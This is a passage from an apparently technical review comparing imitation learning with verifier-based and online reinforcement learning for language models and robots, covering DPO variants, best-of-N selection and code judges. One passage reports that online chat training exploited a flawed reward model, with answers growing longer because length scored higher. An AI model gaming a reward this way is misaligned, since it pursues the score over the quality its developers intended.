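If the amount of data (n) grows in proportion to the token budget (H), the first bound grows as √H while the second stays constant. Imitation loses about 20 points when H and n are both 400 and about 100 when both are 10,000, but as a share of the maximum score, the loss falls from 5% to 1%. If n grows while H stays fixed, both losses shrink towards zero, which fits Swamy and colleagues' prediction that the advantage disappears with unlimited data.

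The theorem gives a different reason for the advantage. Imitation does badly because a limited number of varied examples are not enough to determine exactly which expert produced them. A verifier only has to identify the model's better solutions, so that reinforcement learning can make them more common. Setlur and colleagues explicitly do not assume that verification is easier to learn than generation. A simpler class of verifiers would tighten the second bound, but the difference between 1/√n and 1/n does not require one.

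Setlur and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. The model received five numbers and had to produce the five matching tokens in a row, according to a hidden code. Imitation and reinforcement learning both started from GPT2-xl, and the reward came from a verifier trained on scored samples. With 1,024 training problems, imitation fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew. Reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the budget became so large that the verifier's errors hurt its performance. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when the starting model's solutions were less varied.

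They then trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The imitation data joined several wrong attempts to a correct one, to teach the model to keep trying. Best-of-N with a learned verifier was about eight times as token-efficient as imitation and six times as data-efficient, but imitation did better on problems whose solutions varied little.

These results agree with the prediction about longer tasks, but they do not test the proposal. Imitation training used no solutions labelled as failures, whereas DPO learns from both answers in a pair. A larger token budget lets the model search more, but it does not make the problem require more planning. The mathematics experiment also did not include reinforcement learning.

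The anti-concentration condition also limits the result when the starting model is weak. In the mathematics experiment, about a quarter of correct solutions scored far enough above average, so c was roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy, c would be 0.05, and the bound for verifier-based training would be 20 times as large as at c = 1.

### Robots that choose among proposed actions

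Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to robots in *Learn from What We HAVE*. A closed door can look the same whether it opens by pushing or pulling, so the correct actions for one image may conflict. They treat this as heterogeneity and conclude that a verifier's error shrinks as 1/n, while the shortfall of a policy that imitates good actions shrinks only as 1/√n.

The 1/n and 1/√n rates are only loosely comparable, because the first describes how accurately the verifier predicts rewards and the second describes how well the policy performs. An accurate verifier helps only if the policy proposes some good actions, which is why Setlur and colleagues needed their second condition.

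Li and colleagues also calculate how much choosing among proposals helps. Suppose each proposed action works 90% of the time, and the verifier judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently. Choosing between two proposals then raises the success rate to 97%. By the same formula, even unlimited proposals would raise it only to 98.8%, because the verifier sometimes accepts a bad action.

In simulation, Li and colleagues' robot tried to open closed objects such as cabinets. It failed on 2% of objects when a verifier used the history of earlier attempts to choose among proposals. A policy that received the same history but had no verifier failed on 20%. This difference doesn't show that judging proposals was simpler to learn, because the verifier learned from scored actions, including random ones that mostly failed, and had a network designed specially for the task.

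*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison on equal data. The robot dataset contained only successful demonstrations. The verifier learned to match each image and instruction with the action from the same example rather than with actions from other examples, so it needed no labelled failures. On SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark, choosing actions with the verifier gave gains of 22% in familiar conditions and 13% in unfamiliar ones over further policy training on the same data.

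This is closer to the original puzzle, because nobody supplied extra labels. But the verifier was built on separately pretrained image and text encoders, and another model rephrased the instructions, so outside information could still enter the pipeline. The robot also used extra computation to generate and compare actions each time it acted.

### Measuring the gap in language models

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model can improve by judging its own answers. Its version of the generation-verification gap is the increase in the answers' average quality when the model filters them using its own judgments.

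The relative gap is the gap divided by the room for improvement. If filtering raises accuracy on a problem from 40% to 52%, the gap is 12 points and the relative gap is 12/60, or 20%.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute when the judge reasoned before giving a score. The smallest models had essentially no gap, and neither did the Pythia models the team also tried.

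Yet Swamy and colleagues used Pythia models, which improved with a trained reward model. A model's ability to judge when prompted therefore differs from how easily it learns to judge from preferences. The proposal concerns only how easily it learns, so a gap measured by prompting is indirect evidence at best.

Complexity theory does not predict which models will gain from judging their own answers. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one in general, but on small Sudokus only models with about 70 billion parameters gained much. Filtering its answers this way raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's accuracy by 17 percentage points from 8.8%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. On factual trivia, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it, the gain was below one percentage point at every size.

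Song and colleagues also paired models of different sizes. Larger judges increased the gap, while larger generators reduced it, probably because the mistakes of larger generators were harder to spot. Swamy and colleagues had found no visible benefit from using larger reward models to judge summaries. That result may therefore be specific to summarisation, or to reward models trained on a limited number of preferences.

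Later work uses the gap for training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B compares the policy's stories on one criterion at a time, and training adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The resulting policy beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark, compared with 57.5% for training with a fixed rubric. People also preferred its stories 70.5% of the time over those of the original model. But the judge is given the criteria, so it does not have to learn a reward from preferences.

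*ReSyn* (2026) tests a different form of the idea. A language model creates training problems and supplies a program that checks answers, a program that calculates the answer, or the answer itself. During reinforcement learning, validation accuracy rose fastest with the checking programs and slowest with the answers the model supplied directly. This agrees with the view that specifying a good answer is easier than finding one. Again, no reward model was trained on preferences, so the result provides little evidence about how much data such a model needs.

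### How much depends on fresh samples?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of updating the samples as the policy changes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a checker and on chat with a ready-made reward model.

For offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. Online DPO used new answers from the current policy at every step. In semi-online DPO, the model that wrote the answers was updated less often. The comparison also included GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The results are accuracy on Math500 and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

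| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500, but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Most of the remaining improvement did not require new samples at every step. In mathematics, updating the sampling model every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as fully online training. For chat, updating every 100 steps was unstable, but updating every 5 or 10 steps worked well.

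Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO trains on the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model or checker, which is almost the same procedure that Swamy and colleagues call online DPO. The six-point lead in Swamy and colleagues' main experiment therefore doesn't include any benefit from updating the samples, and two-stage training might have done better still with regular updates.

A better reward can't explain the gains in the table either, since offline and online training used the same scores for each task. Fresh samples seem to help on their own, whether or not judging answers is easier to learn than producing them. They also give the policy more chances to exploit a flawed reward model. In chat training, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, although Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for this when choosing which version of each model to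 evaluate.

### Larger models trained to judge code

The main experiment covered only models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show how the advantage changes with scale. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) compares DPO with online reinforcement learning at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but its models learn to judge code rather than write it.

Each model reads a programming problem and two to five attempted solutions, exactly one of which passes every test. It reasons at length and then names one program as correct. The training labels come from running the code. GRPO scores new judgements during training, while DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

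The figures are average accuracies in percent over four test sets. Random guessing would score 32.1%.

| Size | GRPO | DPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44.4 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| 14B | 80.5 | 73.9 | 6.7 |

The smaller DPO model did worse than guessing mainly because it gave a readable final answer only 43% of the time, and every unreadable answer counted as wrong. By a rough calculation, 49% of its readable answers were correct. Those answers may have been to easier problems, but unreadable answers could still account for much of GRPO's lead. The drop in that lead from 23.3 points to 6.7 with the larger model is therefore weak evidence that online training teaches larger models less about judging.

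The trend is clearer on the hardest test set, where the wrong programs passed at least 70% of their tests. GRPO led by 1.9 points at 7B, but DPO led by 0.7 points at 14B, a difference within the margin of error. DPO also cost about a fifth as much at 14B.

The simpler-verifier proposal makes no clear prediction for this task. The final answer is only the number of a program, and a second judge would have to work out which program is correct to decide whether that number is right, which is the original task. This suggests little or no advantage from training a reward model first. But the model also writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, and learning to reason well may be much harder than checking the final number against the recorded result, which suggests a large advantage.

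The experiment shows that a large lead for online training at one model size need not persist at another. Neither method learns a reward model from preferences, so it is still uncertain whether the same is true of learned rewards.

### Software and research agents

Swamy and colleagues expect an especially large advantage for agents. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a large benefit from reinforcement learning with a checker, where the agent must produce code that the checker can prove correct. Imitating reference proofs made the agent worse than it was before training, whereas with reinforcement learning the agent reached 93.5% success at writing code and 76.7% at repairing annotations.

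Much of the gain in writing code came from partial credit for each required statement that the checker could prove. Rewarding only complete success gave a success rate of 71.0%. On the repair task, partial credit added only 1.5 points. These results show that informative feedback on the agent's own attempts is valuable, but the checker supplied that feedback and imitation training did not use it.

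Success in training agents offline would not necessarily contradict the prediction. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to train agents that carry out long research tasks, and argues in its subtitle that online reinforcement learning is not all they need. The agent first attempts each task several times, and the training pairs combine the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones. Like Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO, this resembles what Swamy and colleagues call online DPO, so success with it would not show that direct fitting is enough.

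*Agentic-DPO* (2026) is closer to direct fitting. It samples the agent's own next action at points along expert demonstrations, then applies DPO to these individual actions, without a reward model or full attempts at the task. It improved small agents on tool use and long interactions with users.

This result is compatible with the proposal, because the expert has already done the planning and a good demonstration shows a sensible action at each step. With a preference between whole attempts, the policy must still learn which early actions mattered. If the proposal is right, two-stage training should have an advantage on long tasks mainly when people judge only the finished result.
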